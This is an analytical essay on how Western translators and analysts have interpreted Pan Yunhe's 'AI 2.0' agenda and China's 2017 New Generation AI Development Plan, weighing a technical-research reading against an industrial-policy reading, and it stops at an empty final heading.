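# How Western analysts read China's "AI 2.0" agenda and the 2017 national AI plan

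## What AI 2.0 was and how it reached English readers

In 2016 the Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe gave the name "AI 2.0" to a new stage of artificial intelligence. The name also refers to a state research programme that came out of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), the academy of senior engineers that advises China's government. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan"), a national strategy with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The plan includes Pan's five research directions almost unchanged.

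Much of what English readers know about AI 2.0 and the 2017 plan comes from a small group of translators and analysts, who disagree about what AI 2.0 was. Some read it as a technical vision of where the science was heading, while others read it as industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through targets, subsidies, funds and procurement. Pan's article contains elements of both.

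### Pan's article

In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) built his case on three setbacks in the history of AI. In 1973, James Lighthill reported in Britain that research on robots was so disappointing that it should stop. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began work on a "fifth-generation" computer, with 1,000 processing units drawing inferences in parallel. By 1992 it had spent $850 million without solving the key technical problems. The third setback was Cyc, an encyclopedia of human common sense that, according to Pan, Stanford University began compiling by hand in 1984. Search engines and big data later overtook it.

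Pan attributed all of this to a mismatch between AI and its "information environment", the networks, devices and data that surround it at a given time. He granted that research matters too, but held that the environment and the social goals that come with it always matter more. His cases support this explanation unevenly. Cyc fits well, since hand-written knowledge lost its purpose once machines could gather knowledge from the internet. He drew a different lesson from the Japanese project, that software and innovation should lead and hardware should follow. Lighthill was judging a field that Pan himself conceded was still in its infancy.

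The rest of the article still depends on the claim that the environment drives AI. If it does, a new environment calls for a new AI. By 2016, Pan saw phones and sensors everywhere, vast amounts of data in every medium, and demand from cities, hospitals and factories in place of academic curiosity. He also thought the goal had changed from simulating a human mind on a computer to building systems in which people, machines and networks work together.

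Five research directions follow from this. Big-data-based intelligence turns masses of data into usable knowledge. Pan's example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, though he also complained that deep-learning models are hard to explain and generalise poorly. Crowd intelligence is problem-solving by many people and machines linked online. One example is EyeWire, a Princeton game in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in images of nerve tissue to help trace the connections between cells in the retina. Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video. Pan's example is software that writes descriptions of video clips.

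Hybrid-augmented intelligence combines people and machines in systems, such as exoskeletons, that perform better than either alone. Pan summarized this as "1 + 1 > 2". On autonomous intelligence, he argued for self-directing machines over robots that imitate animals or people. He noted that the US military had tried a four-legged "mechanical mule" and then gone back to unmanned combat vehicles, and he cited unmanned cars and aircraft as successful examples.

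Pan thought machines could overtake human intelligence in specialised fields but were unlikely to overtake human general intelligence within 60 years. This helps to explain why he so strongly emphasised people and machines working together.

The article ends with advice to China. Pan cited more than 330 Chinese cities with "intelligent city" projects, a market of over 80 billion yuan, and a 54 per cent rise in industrial robot sales in 2014. He wanted China to build on what it already had, such as e-commerce, express delivery and Chinese character recognition, and to "plan and implement strategies as soon as possible". For each direction he sketched research topics and uses, such as security and design for cross-media intelligence, or unmanned vehicles and factories for autonomous systems, but he set no output target for any industry. He also asked for cooperation with scientists and think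 tanks abroad.

### From proposal to national plan

Jeffrey Ding, then at the University of Oxford, wrote the fullest early account in English of how AI 2.0 became policy. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) described AI 2.0 as a CAE proposal for a "megaproject", a large state research programme with earmarked money. In July 2016 the government announced 15 megaprojects under its five-year plan for science and technology, on subjects such as quantum communication, neuroscience and the security of national networks, but none on AI. Pan's article came out at the end of December 2016. In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 as the sixteenth megaproject, and on 20 July the State Council released the 2017 plan.

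Ding used this sequence to argue against the common belief that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council. He also cited evidence from 2016, when China's economic planning commission and other agencies issued an AI plan with a market target in the hundreds of billions of yuan and a separate plan for robotics. So the practice of setting output targets for AI predated the AI 2.0 megaproject and came from a different part of the government.

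The State Council set research goals alongside output targets. Most of the analysts discussed here worked from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which describes the three stages as follows.

| Deadline | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | over RMB 150 billion | over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | over RMB 400 billion | over RMB 5 trillion |
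| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over RMB 1 trillion | over RMB 10 trillion |

The planners used "core AI industry" to mean, roughly, firms that make AI itself. Ding explained it as work not tied to any one industry, with applications in particular industries counted as "related", and warned that the line between the two is fuzzy. He put the 2030 core target at about $150 billion. The 2020 target implied tenfold growth in three years from one market-research estimate for 2017, though Ding allowed that the State Council may have started from another baseline. In 2019, *AI Policy and China*, from the DigiChina project that had translated the plan, suggested that the plan's drafters might admit the numbers were "educated guesses".

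All five of Pan's directions appear in the plan's research goals for 2020, but an English reader could easily miss the match because the wording differs. Pan's "crowd intelligence" becomes "swarm intelligence" in the goals section of DigiChina's translation and "mass intelligence" later on, while "hybrid-augmented" becomes "hybrid enhanced" in one place and "human-machine blended" in another. "Swarm" is the most unfortunate choice because it suggests insects or drones, while Pan was thinking of Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites. The State Council also added brain-inspired intelligence to Pan's five directions and listed it first among the fields where it wanted major breakthroughs by 2030.

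### Zhejiang University, the academy and the State Council

Pan's career links AI 2.0 to Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, but the link is easy to overstate, because the 2016 article lists only the CAE as his affiliation. He was the university's president from 1995 to 2006 and executive vice president of the CAE from 2006 to 2014, according to biographical notes by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. *Yunhe Pan*, a short biography from the Computer History Museum, describes him as still a professor at Zhejiang and lists cross-media intelligence among his ideas.

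In his acknowledgements, Pan thanked his Zhejiang colleagues Chun Chen and Yueting Zhuang for conversations and Fei Wu for data. Within weeks, all three had published a paper with him on big data in AI 2.0, *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu and Chen, 2017). They gave the university's college of computer science as their address, while Pan gave the CAE. *Challenges and opportunities* went further than Pan had, and included a move from task-specific systems to "artificial general intelligence" among the aims of AI 2.0. The paper appeared in a special issue of a Zhejiang University journal. In the opening editorial, *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2017) listed the university first among his affiliations and the CAE second. It seems fair to call AI 2.0 a CAE proposal that people at Zhejiang helped to work out in technical detail.

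English-language analysts did not credit the university. Ding credited the CAE with the megaproject. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the 2017 plan, credited the State Council in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* and saw the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) as the force behind the document. They used the phrase "AI 2.0" but did not mention Pan, the CAE or Zhejiang. Half a year later, Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, also listed the plan as the State Council's, with MOST in the lead. They mentioned Pan as head of a new advisory committee, but introduced him as a CAE academician who specialises in advanced manufacturing.

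Someone who read only the translators' commentary of August 2017 would not have learned that an engineer had published the same five directions seven months earlier, as a view of where AI was going. Without that attribution, the list looks as if a ministry drew it up.

### Three channels into English

DigiChina began at New America, an American think tank, and its site is now at Stanford University. Its specialists, who come from several institutions, translate and analyse Chinese documents on digital policy. Four people translated the 2017 plan: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School's China centre, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the analyst Elsa Kania. They published the full text on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the plan's release, put their commentary in a separate piece, and invited corrections. In October 2018, Webster changed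 "Next Generation" in the title to "New Generation". Another English version, from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, uses both words. The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has "new" in its title and "next" in the covering notice. DigiChina also translated the documents that put the plan into effect, starting with the industry ministry's three-year action plan in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

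ChinAI, Ding's newsletter, began as the work of one person. In *The Bostrom of China*, an early issue, Ding offered readers weekly translations of Chinese thinkers on AI policy and strategy. He later told a McKinsey Global Institute podcast that he usually took an article, white paper or blog post he had enjoyed that week, translated it in full, summarized it for English speakers and added reading recommendations. The selection therefore followed his taste and did not aim to cover every official document. By late 2019 the newsletter was "(sometimes) weekly", according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), and had outside contributors, whom Ding paid from voluntary subscriptions. It was still running in 2026, when issues such as ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* previewed ten Chinese articles and let readers vote on which to translate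 next.

CSET's translations serve more as reference material. An outside agency translated a 2018 notice from China's education ministry naming the members of an AI expert group, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation lead, edited and annotated the translation. The ministry had given only names and positions. Murphy added degrees, past posts, research interests and Party membership from public sources, kept the Chinese terms in brackets, marked his additions in purple and linked to the original. The dates of Pan's university presidency come from this document. More recently, CSET (2025) published a footnoted translation of the readout of a Politburo study session on AI. The lecturer at that session was Zheng Nanning, one of the scientists Pan had thanked in 2016.

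These channels overlap a good deal. In 2019 Ding was also a research fellow at CSET. In his 2018 report he thanked Kania and Goodrich for comments and referred readers to DigiChina's English translation of the full plan. When two of these analysts agree about AI 2.0, they may well be drawing on the same text and conversations.

One lecture shows how material moved between ChinAI and DigiChina. The computer-vision researcher Tan Tieniu addressed the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, on 26 October 2018, according to *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*, a note from CCAS, an Indian group that follows Chinese affairs. ChinAI published part of the lecture in English. The translators then completed the translation, and DigiChina edited the full text and published it on 29 November, less than five weeks after the session, as *Read What Top Chinese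 Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018).

Tan, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the legislators a sober talk. He praised the 2017 plan and named human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems, two of Pan's directions, among the coming trends. But he also said that general AI was still in its starting phase, that local governments had "swarmed like bees" into the industry, and that China risked a bubble. To show how far China still had to go, he cited a 2018 University of Oxford report that put its AI capabilities at roughly half those of the United States. This was almost certainly Ding's report, whose index gave China 17 points and the United States 33. Ding, an Oxford student, had called the index a first-cut estimate and told readers not to rely on the exact figures, but Tan left out that caution. Tan's use of the figure reached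 English readers partly through Ding's own newsletter.

Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania translated the 2017 plan into English together, but in the commentary published alongside it they "split up to provide three different views", as DigiChina recalled in 2019. Creemers wrote of a legacy of central planning, Triolo and Webster of a bureaucracy protecting its own position, and Kania of a detailed agenda that might take China past the United States.

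## The case that AI 2.0 was a technical research programme

Kania wrote more about the research than the other translators did. In her part of the commentary by Creemers and colleagues, she acknowledged that official enthusiasm for innovation might be only rhetoric, but she took the plan seriously because it set out an "extensive and detailed agenda" backed by significant funding.

Her argument began with the State Council's admission that China had produced no major original results in AI, lagged in high-performance chips, and had no systematic design for research and development. The remedies she listed included research across the AI 2.0 technologies, shared open-source platforms, new university degrees in AI, and the recruitment of scientists from abroad. She thought the planners were especially interested in work that could change the field's basic methods, such as machine learning that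 adapts by itself, AI modelled on the brain, and machine learning on quantum computers.

Kania expected AI to have both civilian and military uses. The police could use facial recognition and systems that give early warning of threats to public order. The armed forces could use AI for command decisions, equipment and "military deduction", a literal translation of the Chinese term for wargaming. Four days before the translation came out, she had written in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (2017) that China's leaders regarded AI as critical to national power, including defence. But she warned that moving a breakthrough from one domain to another might not be straightforward.

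Kania described the plan's details accurately, but the plan separates Pan's directions from the research that might change the paradigm. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council names eight basic theories. Five are Pan's directions, which the drafters described as research "with clear applied objectives" that could upgrade AI technology. They hoped for a change of paradigm from the other three: high-level machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing.

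### The brain in the 2017 plan

CSET analysts Hannas and Chang (2021) based a much more ambitious reading on the brain-inspired research. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, they argued that the plan contains a top-down programme to literally merge human and artificial intelligence. They included three lines of work in this programme: AI that reproduces the computations of real neurons, maps of the brain's connections, and brain-computer interfaces, which pick up electrical signals from the brain and can turn them into actions.

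They counted the word "brain" 27 times in the plan and "brain-inspired" about 20 times. The counts overlap because "brain-inspired" contains "brain". At least one mention probably has little to do with neuroscience, since the "driving brains" in DigiChina's translation sound like software for vehicles.

Hannas and Chang also assigned two of the eight basic theories to the brain programme, which is stronger evidence. Brain-inspired computing plainly belongs there. Hybrid-augmented intelligence belongs there only in part, because the State Council's description lists brain-machine coordination just once, alongside causal models, cloud robotics and teamwork between groups of people and machines.

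Hannas and Chang examined 561 Chinese papers and found that 352 of them, or 63 per cent, dealt with at least one item on a list of goals for brain-inspired AI. They had drawn the list from standard international references, and it included attention, episodic memory, planning, continual learning and brain-like chips. They concluded that Chinese work in this field "aligns with worldwide scientific aspirations". The figure does not mean that 63 per cent of Chinese AI research is about the brain, and it is not evidence of what the State Council intended.

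The same caution applies to their 2020 survey of Chinese AI scientists, in which 74 per cent said that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI, meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task, including new ones. The share was 83 per cent among specialists in brain-inspired AI, who have a professional stake in the answer. The specialists also thought general AI was more than ten years away, while the other AI researchers split evenly between five to ten years and more than ten. The survey is good evidence that many Chinese scientists took the idea seriously, but it came three years after the plan, which the respondents did not write.

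Institutions and budgets are better evidence of the state's commitment. Hannas and Chang found 30 institutes whose main work was in these fields, and a Shanghai research park with a budget of $1.5 billion. In January 2018 China's main research-grant foundation listed nine funding categories for AI inspired by neuroscience and cognition. The individual grants were small. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) counted 69 in 2018, worth $8.1 million in all, though their data were incomplete and they left out two unusually large awards. They also acknowledged that methods relying on big data and heavy computing received most of the resources and attention, in China as elsewhere.

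Hannas and Chang's chronology shows that China's state-backed programme of brain research, which had links to AI, was older than AI 2.0. A national science plan made brain science a priority in 2006, and the government approved a 15-year China Brain Project in March 2016, nine months before Pan's article came out. The State Council included this research in the 2017 plan alongside Pan's directions. Its inclusion supports a technical reading of the plan, but it is weak evidence about what Pan and the CAE had proposed.

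Hannas and Chang also claimed that the merger programme was "absent entirely from the Western dialog on China AI", which is too strong. Four years earlier, Kania had named both "brain-computer collaboration" and "brain-inspired AI" in her commentary, and DigiChina had translated the relevant passages into English on the same day. A narrower claim about the lack of detail would hold up better, because Kania gave the subject a few words in a list, while Hannas and Chang identified the institutes, the people and the grants.

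### "Hybrid" or "merger"

Hannas and Chang translated *hunhe* (混合) as "merger", but the word ordinarily means "mixed" or "hybrid", and Chinese speakers use it for hybrid cars. Hannas and Chang themselves wrote "mixed" when they quoted the plan's goals for 2030. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues complained that some readers had taken the merger for a metaphor, but their endnote to that sentence translates the Chinese phrase as "human-machine hybrid intelligence".

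Most of Pan's examples fit "hybrid" better. An exoskeleton is strapped to the body, but it does not join a mind to a computer. Pan also mentioned wearable devices, intelligent vehicles and surgery in which people and machines work together. In each case the person and the machine remain distinct, and the gain comes from their cooperation.

The idea of a physical union between humans and machines, which Hannas and Chang describe, does appear in places in Pan's own writing. He wrote of "high-level human-machine collaboration and fusion", and he expected AI to enter human life "to the point of being a part of the human body", adding "hybrid-augmented intelligence" in brackets. He also called for research that would integrate biological and machine intelligence.

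Some Chinese researchers have pursued a literal merger of brain and machine. Hannas and colleagues described a centre for brain-machine integration that opened in October 2018 at Zhejiang University, Pan Yunhe's institution. Pan Gang, a computer scientist there, looked forward to a "mixture of biological and machine brain". The start-up NeuraMatrix, which grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, openly aims to enhance the minds of healthy people with implants. Hannas and colleagues presented the company as fulfilling the 2017 plan, but also as unusual, because the stated aim of other Chinese projects of this kind was to help people with disabilities. A literal merger is therefore at the far end of what Pan Yunhe meant by hybrid-augmented intelligence, and treating it as the meaning of the whole research direction overstates the case.

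### Crowds and swarms

Kania and the CSET analysts used "swarm intelligence" for Pan's "crowd intelligence", as DigiChina's translation does in places. Pan, following a then-recent paper, had sorted the work of online crowds into three levels of difficulty: handing out small tasks, organising complex workflows, and building communities that solve problems together.

The Chinese term is *qunti zhineng* (群体智能), literally "group intelligence". The context suggests that the plan mainly means people working together. Its passages on this direction concern mass collaboration over the internet, the open sharing of knowledge, and platforms on which groups develop software. DigiChina's translators also tried "collective", "group" and "crowd" in these passages. "Swarm" is a defensible translation of the words alone, because computer scientists also use the term for algorithms modelled on ants and for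 groups of robots. But the plan puts unmanned vehicles and aircraft under a separate heading, autonomous systems. One item, on coordinated decision-making and control by mobile crowds, could include machines.

The correction does little to weaken the technical reading, because neither Kania nor Hannas and Chang based an argument on the word. The word is most likely to mislead readers in Kania's commentary, which ends with the Chinese military's hopes for "intelligentized" warfare.

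### General AI as a state aim

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has made the most sweeping technical case. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argued that general AI had been a research target of the Chinese state since 2017 and later became an explicit policy goal. In his account, Xi Jinping advanced this aim in 2018 by urging scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. A state-backed institute for general AI followed in Beijing in 2020, and the city government adopted measures to promote general AI in 2023. Johnson held that the leadership pursued research breakthroughs and wide deployment together.

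For 2017 itself, Johnson relied on two phrases in the plan. He translated one as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's version has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", so readers who depended on it would have missed the reference to general AI. Johnson's translation is better here, because the Chinese refers to mathematical models and contains *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), now the standard term for general AI.

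Still, the phrase comes at the end of a list of topics under big-data intelligence, one of the eight basic theories. General AI was therefore a research topic in the 2017 plan, and hardly its organising aim. Johnson weakened his own case when he later wrote that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 had "stopped short" of using the Chinese term, because the phrase he had quoted contains it.

The other phrase calls for AI with "high explainability and strong generalization capabilities". A model generalises well if it performs well on data outside its training set, which developers also want from narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays. The wording probably comes from Pan's article, where he said that AI 2.0 would bring machine learning "that is both explainable and more general". Yet Pan did not expect machines to overtake human general intelligence for decades. The phrase is therefore poor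 evidence that the State Council was aiming at human-level AI, though it is good evidence that Pan's technical ideas reached the council.

The paper that Pan published with his Zhejiang colleagues early in 2017 would have given Johnson better support. It listed artificial general intelligence among the aims of AI 2.0, so at least some of the people who worked out the agenda were considering it before the State Council released its plan.

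How much this proves depends on what "general" means. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues preferred "general AI" to "AGI" for the Chinese term because it refers to broadly capable software without assuming that the software must resemble a human mind. Hannas and Chang later played down the difference, telling Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Chinese documents use the two terms interchangeably and that both sides have the same end goal. That may well describe current usage, but it does not establish what the drafters meant by a single item in a list in 2017.

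### What a "first-mover advantage" would be

The plan's opening paragraph calls for China to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and Chang wrote in 2021 that the phrase brought to mind a country using an early lead in AI to build still better AI, until nobody else can compete. Hannas and colleagues were firmer in 2022, writing that for AI the phrase "implies an ever-widening gap", because AI may come to produce better versions of itself.

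In the ordinary business sense, a first-mover advantage is what a firm gains by entering a market early. It can win customers, hire the best people and set the standards that later firms have to follow. The plan's drafters had reason to want this for Chinese companies. They called for faster commercialisation and a "competitive advantage", and they gave companies the main role in setting standards for commercial products.

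In the plan, the phrase probably has close to its ordinary meaning, though it covers more than commerce. In the opening paragraph it appears beside the aim of making China an innovative nation and a global power in science and technology. It appears again in a principle on research, where the drafters linked it to "disruptive breakthroughs" and original innovation. Neither passage mentions AI that improves itself. Hannas and colleagues forecast what an early lead in AI might bring, and they could be right even if the drafters had no such outcome in mind. They also listed "commercial and strategic advantages" among the rewards of early success, which is closer to what the State Council wrote.

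### The resemblance to American reports

All of these arguments depend on the plan's technical content being China's own. Kania gave a reason to doubt this five weeks after her commentary, in a *Foreign Policy* article with Gregory Allen, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). It compared the 2017 plan with three reports that the Obama administration had issued in late 2016. Both governments wanted more long-term research spending, cooperation between companies and the state, a supply of trained people, and measures against the risks of AI, including lost jobs. The match was so close, Allen and Kania wrote, that the Chinese drafters might have had the White House reports on their desks.

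Early in 2018 Kania went further, telling the *New York Times* for its article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* that the American plans were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. A Hoover Institution paper named AlphaGo's success in the spring of 2016 as a catalyst, and suggested that early American moves towards a national strategy had added to Beijing's fear of falling behind.

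The dates allow for American influence. The White House's National Science and Technology Council sent out its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) with a letter dated 13 October. Work on the plan had been public since 3 May, when, by the council's account, the administration announced the responsible subcommittee. Pan was still working on his article on 10 December, when he last consulted one of his sources. He had time to read the American plan, although his 27 references include no White House report.

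The content of AI 2.0 suggests a more limited American influence. Allen and Kania mainly compare policy measures, such as funding, training and partnerships, that almost any government would put in an AI strategy. The research directions overlap in at least one area. According to Federal News Network, the American plan's seven strategies covered collaboration between people and AI, which is close to Pan's hybrid-augmented intelligence. But Pan traced cross-media intelligence to Chinese scientists, and cited a paper on cross-media retrieval he wrote with Zhuang, Wu and another colleague in 2008, eight years before the American reports. Those reports may help explain why the Chinese government added AI 2.0 to its megaprojects in February 2017, but they are a much less likely source of Pan's research directions.

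## The case that AI 2.0 was industrial policy

The industrial reading starts from the funding, training and partnerships that Allen and Kania found in both the American and the Chinese plans. Analysts who favour it mostly pass over Pan's research directions and ask who wanted the 2017 plan and what they stood to gain. Some attributed the plan to habits of central planning, some to a ministry defending its territory, and some to the ambitions of provinces and companies. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since a strong central planner would not need to adopt what the provinces had already begun.

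### A legacy of central planning

In his part of a commentary with colleagues, Creemers compared Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The top glass is the "dominant contradiction", the main tension of a historical period. For 2017, he identified this as the gap between the nation's material needs and its low productivity. Officials derive a cascade of smaller problems from it and must solve them all before the country can move to the next stage. AI was the latest answer to an old problem, after decades of acquiring, borrowing and sometimes stealing foreign technology.

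Creemers thought the 2017 plan had too many aims at once, a fault it shared with an earlier drive to put government and the economy online. Whereas the American moon programme had one simple goal, the State Council had produced something closer to a "Santa's list", with little idea of how to achieve what was on it except by spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy whose consent the drafters needed.

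He also warned against dismissing the plan, because officials had spent political capital on it and would back it with considerable resources. He thought foreigners focused too much on world domination and too little on China's domestic problems, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country and traffic in its largest cities. He was therefore closer to Pan, who had also stressed practical demand, than the talk of central planning suggests.

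In *Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2017), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Lorand Laskai found that the plan listed many technologies but few concrete steps towards them. He considered this normal for a document meant to tell officials what the leadership cares about. He expected "smart courts" and the other spectacular ideas to matter less than the familiar tools of state-guided development: industrial parks for AI firms, pressure on companies in every sector to adopt AI, and changes to education. He still thought the plan might succeed. He expected AI to need a push similar to the one behind electrification in the United States, which took until 1950 to complete, with a great deal of state help.

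Creemers's remark about the moonshot applies to the 2017 plan. Laskai mentioned that some people had compared two megaprojects, AI 2.0 and the China Brain Project, to the Apollo programme. He treated both as the work of academy scientists, already under way when MOST's officials stepped in with their own plan. If he was right, evidence that the 2017 plan was old-fashioned central planning has rather little bearing on AI 2.0.

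### A ministry and its rivals

Triolo and Webster called the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) a "waning" ministry, but they found evidence in the plan's text that MOST was behind it. The drafters had linked AI to almost every other notable state science programme, named a leadership group for science reform as the driver of the work, and placed the plan's new implementation office inside MOST. They did not give the lead to a sometimes competing group that stood above the internet regulator.

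According to Laskai, MOST wanted to stop experts at the CAE and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as other ministries, from steering AI research. He expected this to do harm, because it would add a layer of bureaucracy and because senior MOST officials had a history of interfering in research funding for short-term political ends.

Ding compared the government's 2016 AI plan with the State Council's plan of a year later. The first made four agencies responsible for advancing the industry: the economic planning commission, MOST, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The second put the new office under MOST and, according to Ding, did not mention the other three. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own action plan. This sequence does look like agencies competing for authority over AI. But Ding relied on Laskai for MOST's motives, as Zeng did later, so there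 is less evidence for the claim than the number of analysts repeating it suggests.

The claim that MOST's influence was "waning" also needs qualifying. Half a year later, Triolo and Goodrich described MOST as a small ministry that controlled most of the central government's research money. They considered the planning commission equally influential because it could quickly give companies grants. A ministry that holds the research budget is an obvious choice to run a research plan, whether or not it is losing influence elsewhere.

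Ding found a precedent for AI 2.0 in the national science plan for 2006–2020. In the early 2000s Premier Wen Jiabao brought MOST and the Chinese Academy of Sciences together to draft it, and about 2,000 officials, researchers and managers took part. As the officials shifted the draft towards megaprojects, scientists objected that this gave bureaucrats too much control over research. In the autumn of 2004 a group of prominent scientists, some working abroad, attacked the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. The final plan still contained 16 megaprojects, and AI 2.0 later followed their model.

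The precedent shows that Chinese scientists and officials can publicly dispute a plan. It fits AI 2.0 less well than Ding implied, because this time the engineers' academy had asked for the megaproject. Even if MOST did take the agenda away from the academies, it kept their list of research directions.

Ding also relayed two complaints about megaprojects in general: that they draw money away from projects scientists choose for themselves, and that they merely repackage existing programmes. He called the second complaint cynical, and both come from works published in 2006 and 2011, years before AI 2.0. Triolo and Goodrich offer more direct evidence. They reported that by February 2018 officials had redirected a limited number of existing programmes, in robotics, medical devices and information technology, towards AI. They also wrote that China might still set up a new AI megaproject, apparently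 unaware that a year earlier the government had added to its list AI 2.0, the programme that gave the agenda its name.

### Provinces and companies

One myth Ding set out to correct in 2018 was that China's approach to AI was "top-down and monolithic". He agreed that the central government played an important guiding role, but saw ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursuing their own interests. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan. Local governments and state-owned companies also ran "guidance funds", which invest public money in start-ups. In 2016 these funds aimed to raise RMB 3.3 trillion, 50% more than private funds raised. By early 2018, however, none of the 911 funds had successfully sold an investment.

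Companies were ahead of the state as well. Triolo and Goodrich argued that the government was "riding a wave" of private development, and they thought officials were keen to take the credit. When MOST named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek as a "national team" in November 2017, it gave each company a field it was already working in.

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, generalised from such observations. Since the market reforms of the late 1970s, local governments have been mainly responsible for growth in their own areas, and they compete for capital, companies and skilled workers. Beijing steers them with loose slogans that each province can adapt. It sometimes adopts local policies that have worked, as it did with schemes to attract overseas talent, which began in cities such as Wuxi. Zeng argued that AI policy had also moved from the provinces to the centre.

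Zeng's main evidence is a count of provincial plans. Ten provinces issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. Counting provinces that appear in both years only once, 14 provinces had 20 plans before 2017. All 14 issued more after the State Council's announcement, and Zeng suspected that many of these were old plans relabeled to attract central government money.

The count depends on what qualifies as an AI plan. Zeng's example is Guangdong's February 2016 plan for intelligent manufacturing. Nine months earlier, the State Council had published Made in China 2025, a national programme covering smart manufacturing and robotics, so Guangdong may well have been following Beijing. Zeng also pointed to provincial plans from as early as 2009, before central policy on the "internet of things" began, which he dated to 2012. But Triolo and Goodrich dated the central government's effort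 in that field to 2008.

Zeng showed that provincial plans came before the national one, but he did not trace any part of the national plan back to a province, which is a more serious gap. The five research directions, at least, came from Pan.

His figures on output targets are better evidence. He added up what the provinces hoped their AI industries would produce by 2020 and compared the totals with the State Council's targets. He acknowledged in a note that Hunan's deadline was 2021 and Zhejiang's 2022, so the table also gives the totals without those two provinces.

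| Targets for 2020, in RMB billion | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | 150 | 1,000 |
| Provinces in Zeng's count | 344 (11 provinces) | 2,000 (10 provinces) |
| The same without Hunan and Zhejiang | 284 (9 provinces) | 1,400 (8 provinces) |
| Count by the Qianzhan research institute | 429 (12 provinces) | 1,715 (10 provinces) |

The targets of Shanghai (100 billion) and Sichuan (50 billion) would alone have met the national target for the core industry. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level units, and most of them are missing from these sums. A planner dividing a national target among the provinces would not end up with numbers like these, although the State Council had set only a minimum and provinces were free to aim higher. The provinces were competing for the same companies and engineers, and a high target helped attract them. One Chinese AI expert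 told Zeng not to make a fuss about the figures, because missing them doesn't count as failure and the value of the industry depends on how one calculates it.

Zeng cited Ding's 2018 report on both sides of the argument. In the main text, he listed it among works that describe a unified "whole-of-nation" or "whole-of-society" effort, but in a note he treated it as an exception to the top-down view. The report gives some support to both readings. Ding called the "whole-of-society" push typical of China's centrally guided development and wrote that the State Council's directives strongly guide universities and companies, but he also wrote that the approach was not monolithic. These statements are compatible because a signal from Beijing can reach everyone while each recipient uses it for its own ends.

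Creemers, reviewing Zeng's 2022 book *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, reached a similar view. He found the case for local initiative convincing but thought Zeng drew too stark a choice between top-down and bottom-up. He preferred the phrase "call and response" for the relationship between the centre and the localities, which fits Guangdong's timing well. Ian Forsyth, in a *Book Review* for Air University, accepted that Chinese AI policies were many-sided but was less persuaded that they lacked unity. Local rivalry may even be deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that policymakers in the mid-2010s fostered fierce competition between local governments to become AI hubs.

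### What the output targets measure

English-language reports sometimes described the plan's targets as "market size". Ding pointed out in a footnote that the Chinese term means gross output, everything an industry sells to final users and to other industries.

The State Council set a target for Chinese production rather than market size, as one would expect from industrial policy, because a market grows when buyers spend more, whoever the seller is. If Chinese hospitals bought all their diagnostic software from American companies, China's market for medical AI would grow while Chinese output stayed at zero.

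Gross output also counts some value more than once. Suppose one company sells a voice chip for 100 yuan to another, which builds it into a speaker and sells the speaker for 300. Gross output is 400 yuan, although the customer spent only 300. A target of RMB 1 trillion in gross output is therefore less ambitious than a contribution of RMB 1 trillion to national income, and forecasts of market size are a poor benchmark for it. Ding made that comparison on the next page, where he compared the 2025 core target of about $60 billion with forecasts for the world AI market that ranged from $644 million to $126 billion.

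The provincial targets may add up to so much because the line between core and related industries is unclear. Double counting does not explain the high total, because the national target counts sales in the same way. Gross output is also a poor measure of research. A company can add to it by putting imported chips into its products, without inventing anything, and a new theory of machine learning adds nothing until somebody sells something based on it. The output targets and Pan's research directions could therefore give officials conflicting priorities.

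### Policy for a general-purpose technology

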